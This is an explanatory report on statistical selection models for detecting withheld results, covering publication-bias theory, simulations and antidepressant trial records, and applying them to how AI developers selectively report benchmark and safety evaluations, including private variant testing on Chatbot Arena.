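As in the random-effects model, each study's estimate scatters normally around its own true effect. The theorem for meta-analyses, which they call meta-studies, adds three conditions:

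- The chance of publication depends only on the z-score.
- True effects are independent of standard errors, so precise studies do not tend to measure larger or smaller effects than imprecise ones.
- Standard errors vary, and cover at least some continuous range.

With unlimited published results, these conditions determine the distribution of true effects and the relative probability of publication at every value of z. This holds even if the publication weights are neither monotone nor a step function.

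The theorem works because imprecise studies should look like precise ones with noise added. For example, latent estimates with a standard error of 2 have the same distribution as latent estimates with a standard error of 1 plus normal noise with a variance of 2² − 1² = 3. If the published estimates do not fit this pattern, the difference must come from selection.

Andrews and Kasy give the example of a journal that publishes every significant result and one in ten of the others. They suppose that true effects average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The average published estimate is then about 1.5 among studies with a standard error of 0.5, and about 2.4 among studies with a standard error of 2. If the journal published everything, the average would be 1 in both groups, because sampling error does not shift the average.

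The proof, in Andrews and Kasy's appendix, compares studies at neighbouring levels of precision:

1. Divide the density of published z-values at one level by the density at the other. A result with a given z has the same chance of publication at both levels, so that chance cancels out.
2. Use what remains, which depends only on the true effects and a constant, to work out the distribution of true effects.
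3. Calculate how z-values would be distributed without selection.
4. Divide the published density by this latent density. The result is the relative probability of publication at each z.

This procedure needs far more data than most meta-analyses have. In their main text, Andrews and Kasy instead assume a step function for publication and a simple formula for the true effects.

The independence of true effects and standard errors is a strong assumption, and *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) explains how it can fail when a dataset mixes different kinds of studies. Researchers who expect a small effect may choose a larger sample, in which case the more precise studies will have smaller true effects even without selection. Under a model that assumes independence, this pattern would look like a sign of withheld results. Differences in units cause a similar problem. If some studies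 measure effects in dollars and others in euros, the choice of currency changes the effect and the standard error together.

Applying the method separately to groups of similar studies can make the assumption more plausible, since independence then only has to hold within each group. Andrews and Kasy also checked the assumption using 18 economics experiments that other researchers had repeated. The published results alone implied that nonsignificant findings were 3.8% as likely to be published as significant ones, and the replications implied 2.9%.

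### Selection that leaves no trace

Andrews and Kasy's working paper slightly relaxes the condition that publication depends only on z. It lets the chance of publication also depend on the standard error, provided that a given standard error multiplies the chance by the same factor at every z. For example, if journals reject half of all small studies regardless of their results, the relative weights do not change. However, M does not include those rejected studies, even though they are missing too.

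Other departures can make selection impossible to detect. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, imagines an editor who calculates the probability that each result comes from a positive true effect, and publishes the result with that probability. If true effects, measured in standard errors, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the editor rejects half of all results, and a third of the published ones come from studies with negative true effects. Yet the published z-values have exactly the distribution they would have if every study had a positive true effect and the editor had published everything.

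This editor's rule is monotone in the one-sided p-value, since a higher z always raises the chance of publication. Faridani shows that observing standard errors does not help if the editor also considers them, even when the standard errors are independent of the true effects. This doesn't contradict Andrews and Kasy's theorem, because the editor's decision then depends on more than z.

Repeating an evaluation and reporting only the best result can also go undetected. Suppose a team runs every evaluation ten times and publishes only the highest z-value, withholding the other nine. Faridani proves that the published z-values can look as though nothing was withheld if the true effects are spread out enough. For independent runs, a normal distribution of true effects with a standard deviation of one standard error is enough, however many times the team repeats each evaluation. The same published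 record could therefore come from a team that withholds nothing or from a team that has smaller true effects and withholds 99% of its results.

Faridani concludes that z-values alone can't put an upper limit on how much selective reporting has exaggerated the effects unless the analyst makes specific assumptions about how results were selected for reporting.

### Jumps at a threshold

A sharp cutoff is easier to detect. Chance error smooths the distribution of z-values, so without selection their density has no jumps, whatever the true effects are. Andrews and Kasy show that if the published density jumps at some value of z, the probability of publication must jump there by the same ratio. For example, if published results are five times as common just above 1.96 as just below, results just above 1.96 are five times as likely to be published.

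This conclusion does not require standard errors to vary or to be independent of true effects. If the weight is also constant on each side of the threshold, the jump is enough to calculate M. Each published result below the threshold then represents five obtained results, four of which are missing.

Few results usually fall close enough to the threshold to measure the jump well. In the 18 economics experiments, Andrews and Kasy compared the bars of a histogram on either side of 1.96 and found a ratio of 4. With their full model, which used all the results and the replications, they estimated a ratio above 30. If both weights are constant, a ratio of 4 implies three missing results for each published nonsignificant one, and a ratio above 30 implies about thirty. A weight function that declines gradually produces no jump.

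### Sixty published results

Suppose a developer publishes 60 results with equal standard errors, 30 with z-values above 1.96 and 30 with lower ones. Because the standard errors are equal, there are no noisier studies to compare with more precise ones, so Andrews and Kasy's theorem does not apply. An analyst fits a monotone model with a weight of 1 above the threshold and a single weight below it.

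If the latent z-values follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, 16.9% of them should be above 1.96. The 30 published results above that threshold then imply 30/0.169 = 178 latent results, 148 of them below it. Only 30 of those 148 were published, so the weight is about 0.20 and about 118 results are missing.

If the mean is 2 instead, 51.6% of the latent results should be above 1.96. The 30 results above the threshold then imply only 28 below it, fewer than the 30 the developer published below it. The estimated weight would be 1.07 without a constraint, but the monotone constraint reduces it to 1, so the estimated number of missing results is zero.

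| Mean of latent z-values | Share above 1.96 | Weight below 1.96 | Results missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.03 | 1,140 |
| 1 | 16.9% | 0.20 | 118 |
| 1.5 | 32.3% | 0.48 | 33 |
| 2 | 51.6% | 1 | 0 |

The model has to estimate the latent mean from the individual z-values. This is feasible if the latent distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1, because the published z-values above the threshold should then average about 2.5 if the latent mean is 1 and about 2.8 if it is 2.

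But a standard deviation of 1 accounts only for chance error, so it assumes every evaluation has the same true effect. If the latent mean is 1 and the true effects have a standard deviation of one standard error, the results above the threshold also average 2.8, but about 61 results are missing.

The results below the threshold could help separate these explanations, but only if they all have the same weight. Suppose that the latent z-values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the chance of publication grows by a factor of 2.7 with each unit of z until it reaches certainty at z = 4. The published z-values would look almost exactly like a complete set of results with a mean of 2. A model with a constant weight would fit them well and give an estimate of zero withheld results, even though the developer had withheld about 680.

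The choice between these answers therefore depends on the assumed shape of the latent distribution. The analyst sees most of the high results but has to extrapolate to the low ones, and distributions that match closely over the high results can differ greatly over the low ones.

Chen (2022), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, found this problem in research on predicting stock returns. An earlier model by Harvey, Liu and Zhu estimated that 44% of the predictors researchers had tried had no true effect. Chen set this share to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged. The two versions gave nearly identical distributions for t-statistics (equivalent here to z-scores) above 2.57, where published results are plentiful, but very different ones near zero. The original version implies about 5.6 attempted predictors for each result above 2.57, while Chen's implies about 3.2.

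Chen then fitted a similar model to 183 published predictors. The 90% confidence interval for the share with no true effect ran from 0% to 70%. The same data put a much firmer limit on how much selection had inflated the published t-statistics, which was at most 28% with 95% confidence.

The choice of distribution can matter even with much more data. Andrews and Kasy analysed 1,000 estimates, from 37 studies, of how minimum wages affect employment. They estimated how likely a significant increase in employment was to be published, relative to a significant decrease. The ratio was 0.70 with a heavy-tailed distribution of true effects, 0.23 with a normal distribution, and 1.17 when they left the shape unrestricted. All three figures are imprecise, but the first two suggest that researchers withheld some findings of job gains, and the third does not.

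## How accurate are selection models when the truth is known?

Selection models are accurate when their assumptions about true effects and publication hold. When those assumptions fail, the models often fail to detect strong selection, and their confidence intervals are too narrow. Researchers have tested them by simulating studies and hiding some of the results, and in fields where an official register lists the trials conducted.

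### Simulated literatures

Schimmack simulated sets of 100, 300 or 1,000 studies under 5,184 conditions. The conditions differed in study size, average true effect, heterogeneity, the shape of the distribution of true effects, and the share of significant results that were false positives (0 to 60%).

The type of selection also varied across conditions. In a third of them, researchers published everything. In another third, selection was step-shaped, so every nonsignificant result had the same reduced chance of publication. In the rest, selection was graded, so the chance of publication rose gradually instead of jumping at the significance threshold. Both types of selection were designed to withhold 70% of nonsignificant results.

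Schimmack compared six methods of detecting selection, and two did better overall than the others. One was a selection model with a single step, which assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution and estimates one weight for all nonsignificant results. The other was z-curve, which Schimmack helped to develop and favours in the paper.

Z-curve uses only the significant results to estimate what share of all results should be significant. If most significant z-scores are just above 1.96, the studies probably had little chance of reaching significance, so there should be many nonsignificant results. Suppose z-curve estimates that half of all results should be significant, but two thirds of the published ones are. The odds of significance should be 1 to 1 but are 2 to 1 among published results, which implies a weight of 0.5 for nonsignificant results.

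The table shows how often each method detected selection.

| Studies | False positives among significant results | One-step model, step selection | One-step model, graded selection | Z-curve, step selection | Z-curve, graded selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 77% | 37% | 43% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 95% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| 100 | 20% | 38% | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 58% | 21% | 41% | 33% |
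| 100 | 60% | 37% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 52% | 7% | 34% | 33% |

With 100 studies and no false positives, the one-step model detected step-shaped selection 77% of the time but graded selection only 37% of the time. False positives reduced its power further, partly because a mixture of real and nonexistent effects does not follow a normal distribution. When 60% of significant results were false positives and selection was graded, the model flagged selection in 5% of sets of 100 studies and 7% of sets of 1,000. It flagged selection about as often when no results had been withheld, in 4% and 8% of sets respectively. In those conditions, the test provided almost no information about whether results had been withheld, even with 1,000 studies.

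The model's 95% confidence intervals for the amount of selection contained the true amount only about half the time, often because the upper limit was too low. In conditions that suited the model, with little heterogeneity, no false positives and step-shaped selection, they contained it 94% of the time.

Z-curve's intervals contained the true amount 97% of the time. However, its developers had already validated the intervals with the same simulation design, and had widened them by 5 percentage points to make sure coverage was high enough. The intervals can also be too wide to be much use. Schimmack applied both methods to 862 results on social priming, the idea that subtle cues change people's behaviour. The one-step model's interval for the weight of nonsignificant results was 0.51 to 0.73. Z-curve's was 0.14 to 1, so researchers might have withheld anywhere from none to 86% of the nonsignificant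 results.

Z-curve overestimates selection when p-hacking produces many barely significant results, and underestimates it when researchers prefer larger effects even among their significant results.

All studies within a simulated condition had the same sample size, which made the simulations unusually hard for selection models in one respect. Andrews and Kasy's theorem separates selection from true effects by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones, and equal sample sizes ruled out that comparison. The models might do better in a literature with varied sample sizes, although their assumed distribution of true effects would still have the wrong shape.

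Schimmack did not test the monotone model, which has about one step for every two studies. These steps could follow graded selection more closely than a single step can, but they might also reduce the model's power. Schimmack mentions a 1996 simulation by Hedges and Vevea in which a selection model had less than a 25% chance of detecting even extreme selection among 100 studies, and suggests that the model's several steps may be one reason.

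### When selection appears to run backwards

Schimmack also gives two individual simulations that show how the one-step model succeeds and fails. In the first, every study had the same true effect and about a 50% chance of reaching significance. Schimmack removed half of the nonsignificant results at random, so their true weight was 0.5. The model's estimate was close, at 0.54, although its 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.59 narrowly excluded the true value.

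In the second simulation, the true effects averaged zero but were skewed, with many small effects and a few large ones. A study's chance of publication rose with its power, meaning its probability of reaching significance. Selection again removed half of the nonsignificant results. This time the estimated weight was 1.20, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.30, which would mean that nonsignificant results were more likely to be published than significant ones.

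The model's estimates were wrong because it attributed the shape of the distribution to selection. The normal distribution had to be wide to fit the few large effects, and a wide one predicts fewer results near zero than there were. The model therefore fit the surplus near zero as a preference for nonsignificant results. Its correction also increased the bias, raising the average effect from 0.13 standard deviations in the published studies to 0.17, when the true value was zero.

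A monotone constraint would reduce the weight of 1.20 to 1, so the estimate would indicate no selection instead of reverse selection, even though half of the nonsignificant results were missing. The estimated effect would then be the uncorrected 0.13, which is at least better than 0.17. But a weight well above 1 suggests that something is wrong with the model, and the constraint would hide that warning. Analysts who use the monotone model should therefore also fit an unconstrained version and check whether any weights rise with the p-value.

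Weights above 1 also occur in real data. In Schimmack's reanalysis of 74 meta-analyses from applied psychology, the average weight was 1.43 and the median 0.94. Schimmack concludes that there was little selection on average. Z-curve supports this, since the share of significant results was only 7 percentage points higher than expected. The second simulation shows that the high weights alone would not justify that conclusion.

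Z-curve did somewhat better on the skewed data. It estimated that the share of significant results was 13 percentage points too high, which was the right direction. But even with more than 2,000 significant results, its 90% interval ran from −5 to 20 points, so the estimate was still consistent with no selection.

### Why some confidence intervals have to be infinite

Moss (2021) proved in *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model* that any method that guarantees 95% coverage for either the average effect or the heterogeneity in Hedges's model must have some chance of producing an infinitely long confidence interval. A method that always gives a finite interval, as most standard ones do, must therefore fall short of 95% coverage for some true values.

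The simplest case is a journal that publishes only significant positive results. Suppose that every study has a standard error of 1, so a result x must be above 1.96 to appear. Suppose also that the latent results have a mean of −n and a variance of n, most of it due to heterogeneity. Their density is proportional to

exp(−(x + n)² / 2n) = exp(−n/2) · exp(−x) · exp(−x² / 2n)

The first factor is the same for every x, so dividing by the overall chance of publication cancels it. As n grows, the last factor approaches 1. The distribution of published results therefore approaches an exponential, proportional to exp(−x), and is almost the same for any large n.

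For example, the published results average 2.92 if the latent mean is −100 and 2.96 if it is −1,000. Telling these apart would take thousands of published results, and larger values of n are even harder to separate. If the published results look exponential, the data can't rule out any of these means, so any finite endpoint for the interval would be arbitrary.

A latent mean of −100 is absurd because only about one result in 10²⁴ would reach significance, so researchers would have to run an impossible number of studies to publish even one. But the likelihood covers only published results, so it does not penalise a model that implies a huge number of unpublished ones.

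Moss extends the theorem to models with several steps and unknown weights. These models already require that the weight never rise with the one-sided p-value, so a monotone constraint does not rule out infinite intervals. The theorem does not establish how often infinite intervals occur, and they may be rare with good data. However, Moss notes that software for Hedges's model sometimes estimates a hugely negative average effect and improbably large heterogeneity, the same combination as in the proof.

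Moss suggests a Bayesian solution, which starts with a prior distribution that makes extreme values unlikely. For effects measured in standard deviations, Moss recommends a normal prior for the average effect with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes an average effect of −100 effectively impossible. But when the data are weak, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

In *A Robust Bayesian Copas Selection Model for Quantifying and Correcting Publication Bias*, Bai and colleagues (2020) simulated sets of 30 studies and fitted several versions of the Copas model, in which selection depends on both the estimate and its standard error. When the true effects were skewed or included outliers, the Bayesian versions had less bias and better coverage than the others, even when they wrongly assumed that those effects were normally distributed. Versions that allowed for outliers did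 better still.

### Antidepressant trials

Real tests of selection models are rare because they require a list of the unpublished studies. In *Footprint of Publication Selection Bias on Meta-Analyses*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) adjusted more than 68,000 meta-analyses for selection. They note that they could not compare the results with the complete scientific record because much of it is not public.

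Antidepressants are an exception. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to register every trial they intend to use in support of an application, including the planned analysis, and to report the results later. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the published literature on 12 drugs with the FDA's files, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

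| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared to have positive results. According to the FDA, only 51% of all the trials were positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA data.

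These counts give the weight directly, without a model. Companies published 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others, so the relative weight of the others was 0.40. But eleven of the fourteen published nonpositive trials looked positive in the journal articles, leaving only three nonpositive results. A selection model fitted to those articles would probably estimate a much lower weight.

Turner and colleagues' figures also show that the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 in the FDA's data. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and differences between the articles and the FDA's data raised it further to 0.41. A selection model is designed to correct only the first increase.

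Researchers have applied several selection models to these trials. None of the models below uses a step function of the p-value, so their results are evidence about selection models in general rather than the monotone model in particular.

Bai and colleagues fitted their Bayesian model to 50 published trials. The model reduced the estimated effect from 0.41 to 0.24, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.36. The FDA's figure was 0.31, so the model overcorrected, but its error of 0.07 is smaller than the original error of 0.10. Only the adjusted interval contains 0.31, since the unadjusted interval runs from 0.36 to 0.46.

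Duan, Piao and colleagues (2020), in *Testing for publication bias in meta-analysis under Copas selection model*, checked whether a test for selection would give the right result both with and without the unpublished trials. The test detected selection in the published trials alone (p < 0.01) but found no significant evidence of it when the researchers added the unpublished trials (p = 0.24).

*Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* (Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud, 2012) compared estimates for 12 drugs with the FDA's figures. A selection model that assumes less precise trials are less likely to be published brought the estimates closer to them for 11 of the drugs and reduced the average error from 0.11 to 0.04. Another common method, which extrapolates from the relationship between effects and standard errors, overcorrected for every drug and had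 an average error of 0.15, worse than making no adjustment.

The selection model made the estimate worse for only one drug, fluoxetine (Prozac), whose trials had all been published. The model assumes that selection works similarly for every drug, so it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. For sertraline (Zoloft), with 60% of trials unpublished, it removed only about a third of the error.

The model may also have succeeded for the wrong reason. Turner and colleagues found that published and unpublished trials were about the same size, with medians of 153 and 146 patients, so a model that attributes nonpublication to low precision misdescribes what happened. Trinquart and colleagues also supplied prior guesses about the chance of publication, with medians of 80% for the most precise trials and 40% for the least precise. They acknowledge that such guesses can overwhelm the data when there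 are few trials. The actual publication rate was 69%, so the guesses were roughly right from the start.

### Other fields with a known denominator

The strength of selection can change over time. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials were published. Of the other 15, seven were published accurately, two appeared only in a combined article with a positive conclusion, and six were unpublished. The relative weight of nonpositive trials had therefore risen from 0.40 to 0.60. The inflation of the average effect had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. A weight estimated from the older trials would have exaggerated selection among the newer ones.

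Selection also affects research without a commercial sponsor. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* examined 55 trials of psychological treatments for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found that 13 were never published. Adding the unpublished results reduced the average benefit over control conditions from 0.52 to 0.39 standard deviations.

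Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) tracked 221 survey experiments run through Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS). Because TESS ran the surveys, it had a record of every experiment, published or not. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up, so most of the selection took place before any journal saw the work.

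Even a complete list of studies can be too short to prove selection. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found that 4 of 24 trials in the FDA's files were unpublished. Three of these failed to show that the drug was better than placebo, and in the fourth the drug did worse than a competing drug. Yet the association between a trial's outcome and its publication was not statistically significant. A selection model fitted to only the 20 published trials would have had even less information.

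### Comparing the model with replications

When no register exists, replications can provide a check. Suppose researchers repeat a set of published experiments with the same sample sizes and report every outcome. Without selection, significant originals with nonsignificant replications should be as common as nonsignificant originals with significant replications. If the first pattern is thirty times as common, significant originals must have been thirty times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones. This reasoning holds for any distribution of true effects, whether or not precise and imprecise studies measure similar effects.

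Andrews and Kasy used this approach to check their selection model's estimates, which were based on published results alone. They applied it to the 18 economics experiments, where the two sets of estimates were close but imprecise, and to 73 psychology experiments. The table gives the chance of publication relative to that of a result significant at the 5% level.

| Original result | Estimate using replications | Estimate from published results alone |
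|---|---|---|
| Not significant at the 10% level | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level | 20.5% | 30.6% |

In both fields, estimates from the published results alone slightly understated selection but were broadly correct. This is the best evidence that a step-function model can work on real data, including data that mix experiments on many topics. It also suggests that Schimmack's worst conditions are not typical of every literature.

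However, the two estimates are not fully independent, because both assume that selection has steps at the same conventional thresholds and both model true effect sizes with the same family of distributions. Andrews and Kasy got broadly similar results without the second assumption. Also, in economics, the replicators chose the most important significant finding from each paper, so the estimated weight reflects their choice as well as the journals' decisions. The two methods would give similar estimates of that weight even if the journals had been much less selective.

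Of the 73 original psychology results, 62 had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, but only 28 still did after Andrews and Kasy adjusted for selection. The adjusted estimates matched the replications fairly well when the original z-score was small, but less well when it was large.

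## What is known about which AI evaluations developers report?

No public register lists the evaluations that AI developers run, so researchers can't compare published results with a full record, the way Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with the FDA's files. Researchers have counted the evaluations that developers publish and judged how fully developers describe them. This work shows that developers choose what to present, but it rarely shows what they left out. The main exception is a 2025 study that uncovered dozens of private tests on a public leaderboard.

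### Benchmarks in release announcements

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when announcing new models in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and four Chinese companies. They highlighted at least one benchmark in 112 of their 139 releases, and 231 different benchmarks in total.

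The developers' choices overlapped little. Most benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most common benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

Pairing each of the 11 developers with each of the 231 benchmarks gives 2,541 combinations. Baack and colleagues' figures imply that in about four fifths of them, the developer never highlighted the benchmark in 2025. If there were a withheld result behind every such case, developers would have withheld more than 2,000 results.

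Most of the gaps probably have more ordinary explanations. The dataset covers models that generate images, audio or video as well as text, and tests of image generation don't apply to models that produce only text. About 28% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so developers could not have used them for earlier releases. Developers also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and their competitors may have had little interest in running those. Finally, Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, and a result missing from one may still appear in the longer technical report that often accompanies a new model.

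The dataset is therefore good evidence that developers choose what to highlight, but not that they hide bad results. Baack and colleagues describe the highlighted benchmarks as a curated subset that probably does not reflect everything developers run internally. Developers also present the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as one, and others used it as evidence of reasoning or of the ability to act as an agent. This suggests that marketing influences how developers present benchmarks. *GardenBench* cites the paper to support its claim that weaker results go undisclosed, but the dataset contains no unpublished scores, so it cannot establish that claim. Doing so would require evidence that a developer ran a test, saw the result and then withheld it.

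### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a score that accounts for the strength of its opponents. If one model scores 100 points more than another, users should prefer it about 64% of the time. A lead of 10 points corresponds to about 51%.

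Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena at once and published a score only for the version they chose. They collected about 5,800 match-ups between January and March 2025 and identified the developers of anonymous models from the models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for image understanding had another 16 from Meta. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

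Testing many variants raises the best score even if all the variants are equally good, because some will get more favorable votes by chance. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2.0. The gain in points therefore depends on how widely the scores are spread.

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. The first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

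They also ran a small experiment on the real site. First they submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, the company where many of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Then they submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operator, LMArena, rejected much of the criticism. It said that any developer can test as many variants as capacity allows, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to the real site. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote on the released model. It also noted that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping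 confidence intervals, and attributed the difference between them to chance.

LMArena is right about the identical copies, but a developer who publishes only the best score exploits this chance variation. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5, perhaps because its calculation assumed more votes per model than the Cohere copies received. By either calculation, luck adds well under 100 points.

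New votes gradually reduce this bias. If a model joins the leaderboard with 2,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, the bias roughly halves. LMArena planned to label scores "provisional" until a model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

A developer can gain much more if its variants really differ. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model. The published score is then accurate for that model if the public gets the same version, but Singh and colleagues point out that the site did not guarantee this. Even if the score is accurate, readers do not learn whether it came from the developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

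Private tests also give developers more user prompts, which they can train on. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the style of the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that an AI judge grades ArenaHard, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters. Training for the test in this way is a separate problem from withholding results.

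Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and LMArena runs it. LMArena did not dispute that private testing takes place, and it confirmed that it publishes results only for publicly available models. Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores, so outsiders cannot say how much worse the unpublished variants did. They discovered the variants by watching the tests themselves. Faridani's proof about reporting the best of many attempts suggests that the published scores alone might have contained no sign of the variants.

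### Reports on chemical and biological risk

Release announcements contain little information about safety. None of the 231 benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' dataset tested a model for bias, potential harms or resistance to malicious instructions. Developers generally put such results in the accompanying technical reports, known as model reports, model cards or system cards.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting AI evaluations after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria include whether a report gives the number of questions, the exact version of the model tested, the uncertainty in the score and the performance of human experts. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated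 grading, so not all apply to every test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. The table shows how many applicable criteria the reports met at least partly.

| Developer | Model | Evaluation | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
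| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented evaluations | 5 of 19 |

All three reports came out before the standard did, so the developers were not trying to meet it. But the analysts chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published no report at all for their main models. Scoring also involved judgment, though two analysts assessed most of the evaluations independently, and the companies could object before the scores became final.

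Seven of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison were not even partly met by any report. No report gave an example question with its answer or specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion about the risk. None fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, such as the prompts and tools they used. Developers may have left some of this out for security reasons, or because they worried that published questions would end up in the training data of future models.

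Leaving out a comparison can make a result hard to interpret even when every published number is correct. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When the analysts added experts' scores from other sources, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one test, the experts had answered a harder version of the questions. Google did give confidence intervals for its virology test, unlike the other two developers.

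The choice of test format can have a similar effect. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that created the test, later gave both models a harder version that asked for all the correct answers. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the new model seemed more capable. SecureBio recommends the harder format, but it was not public when OpenAI wrote its report, so this does not show that OpenAI withheld a worse result.

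McCaslin and colleagues also discuss selective testing. A developer might publish only results from tests run with safeguards in place, which would make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Under their standard, developers should state which safeguards were active, how many times they ran each test and how the model did under alternative conditions. However, none of the 28 criteria covers the total number of evaluations, so a developer could meet the standard for one test and leave out nine others.

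### Transparency scores

The same limitation applies to broader measures of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering subjects from training data to a model's effects after release. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Six companies that took part in both years scored lower, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral), but the new indicators may also account for part of those declines.

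The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into taking part. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The index covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, the same models or model families as in the STREAM comparison. These three companies were in a middle group that averaged 36.

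Most companies published evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to reproduce them. Only some let outsiders test a model before its release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, although such overlap can make scores misleadingly high. Companies disclosed even less about social impact. How people use the models and the economic effects of that use were among the subjects they disclosed least about.

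The index gives companies credit for evaluating a model before release and publishing the evaluation when the model comes out. As with STREAM, no indicator measures how many other evaluations the company ran. A company can therefore score well while withholding unfavourable results, or score badly despite publishing every result if it explains little about them.

### Why a result may be absent

Outsiders usually know only that a result is missing, not why. There are at least six possible reasons, some unrelated to selective reporting.

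| Reason | Does a result exist? | Is it selective reporting? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation not run | No | No |
| Result unfavourable | Yes | Yes, if the developer withheld it for that reason |
| Result judged hazardous to publish | Yes | Yes, if the hazard depends on what the result shows |
| Model not released | Yes | Only if the result influenced what the developer released or published |
| Publication delayed | Yes | Only if the result influenced the timing |
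| Benchmark dropped as saturated or faulty | Sometimes | Only if the model's score influenced the decision |

A selection model can help only when publication depends on the results, and even then its weights do not show the developer's motive.

Cost is one reason not to run an evaluation. *GardenBench* cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models grows 3- to 18-fold each year, and gives the example of a $40,000 bill for running nine models on nine benchmarks. Anthropic, for example, has stated that it may skip some laborious tests. A developer might also skip a test because it expects a poor score. The published record would then be too flattering even though no result was withheld.

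Cases of the second kind are hard to document because the unfavourable result has to become public somehow. Meta certainly tested private variants on Chatbot Arena, which comes close to such a case, but their scores remain unknown. Other industries have clearer cases. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

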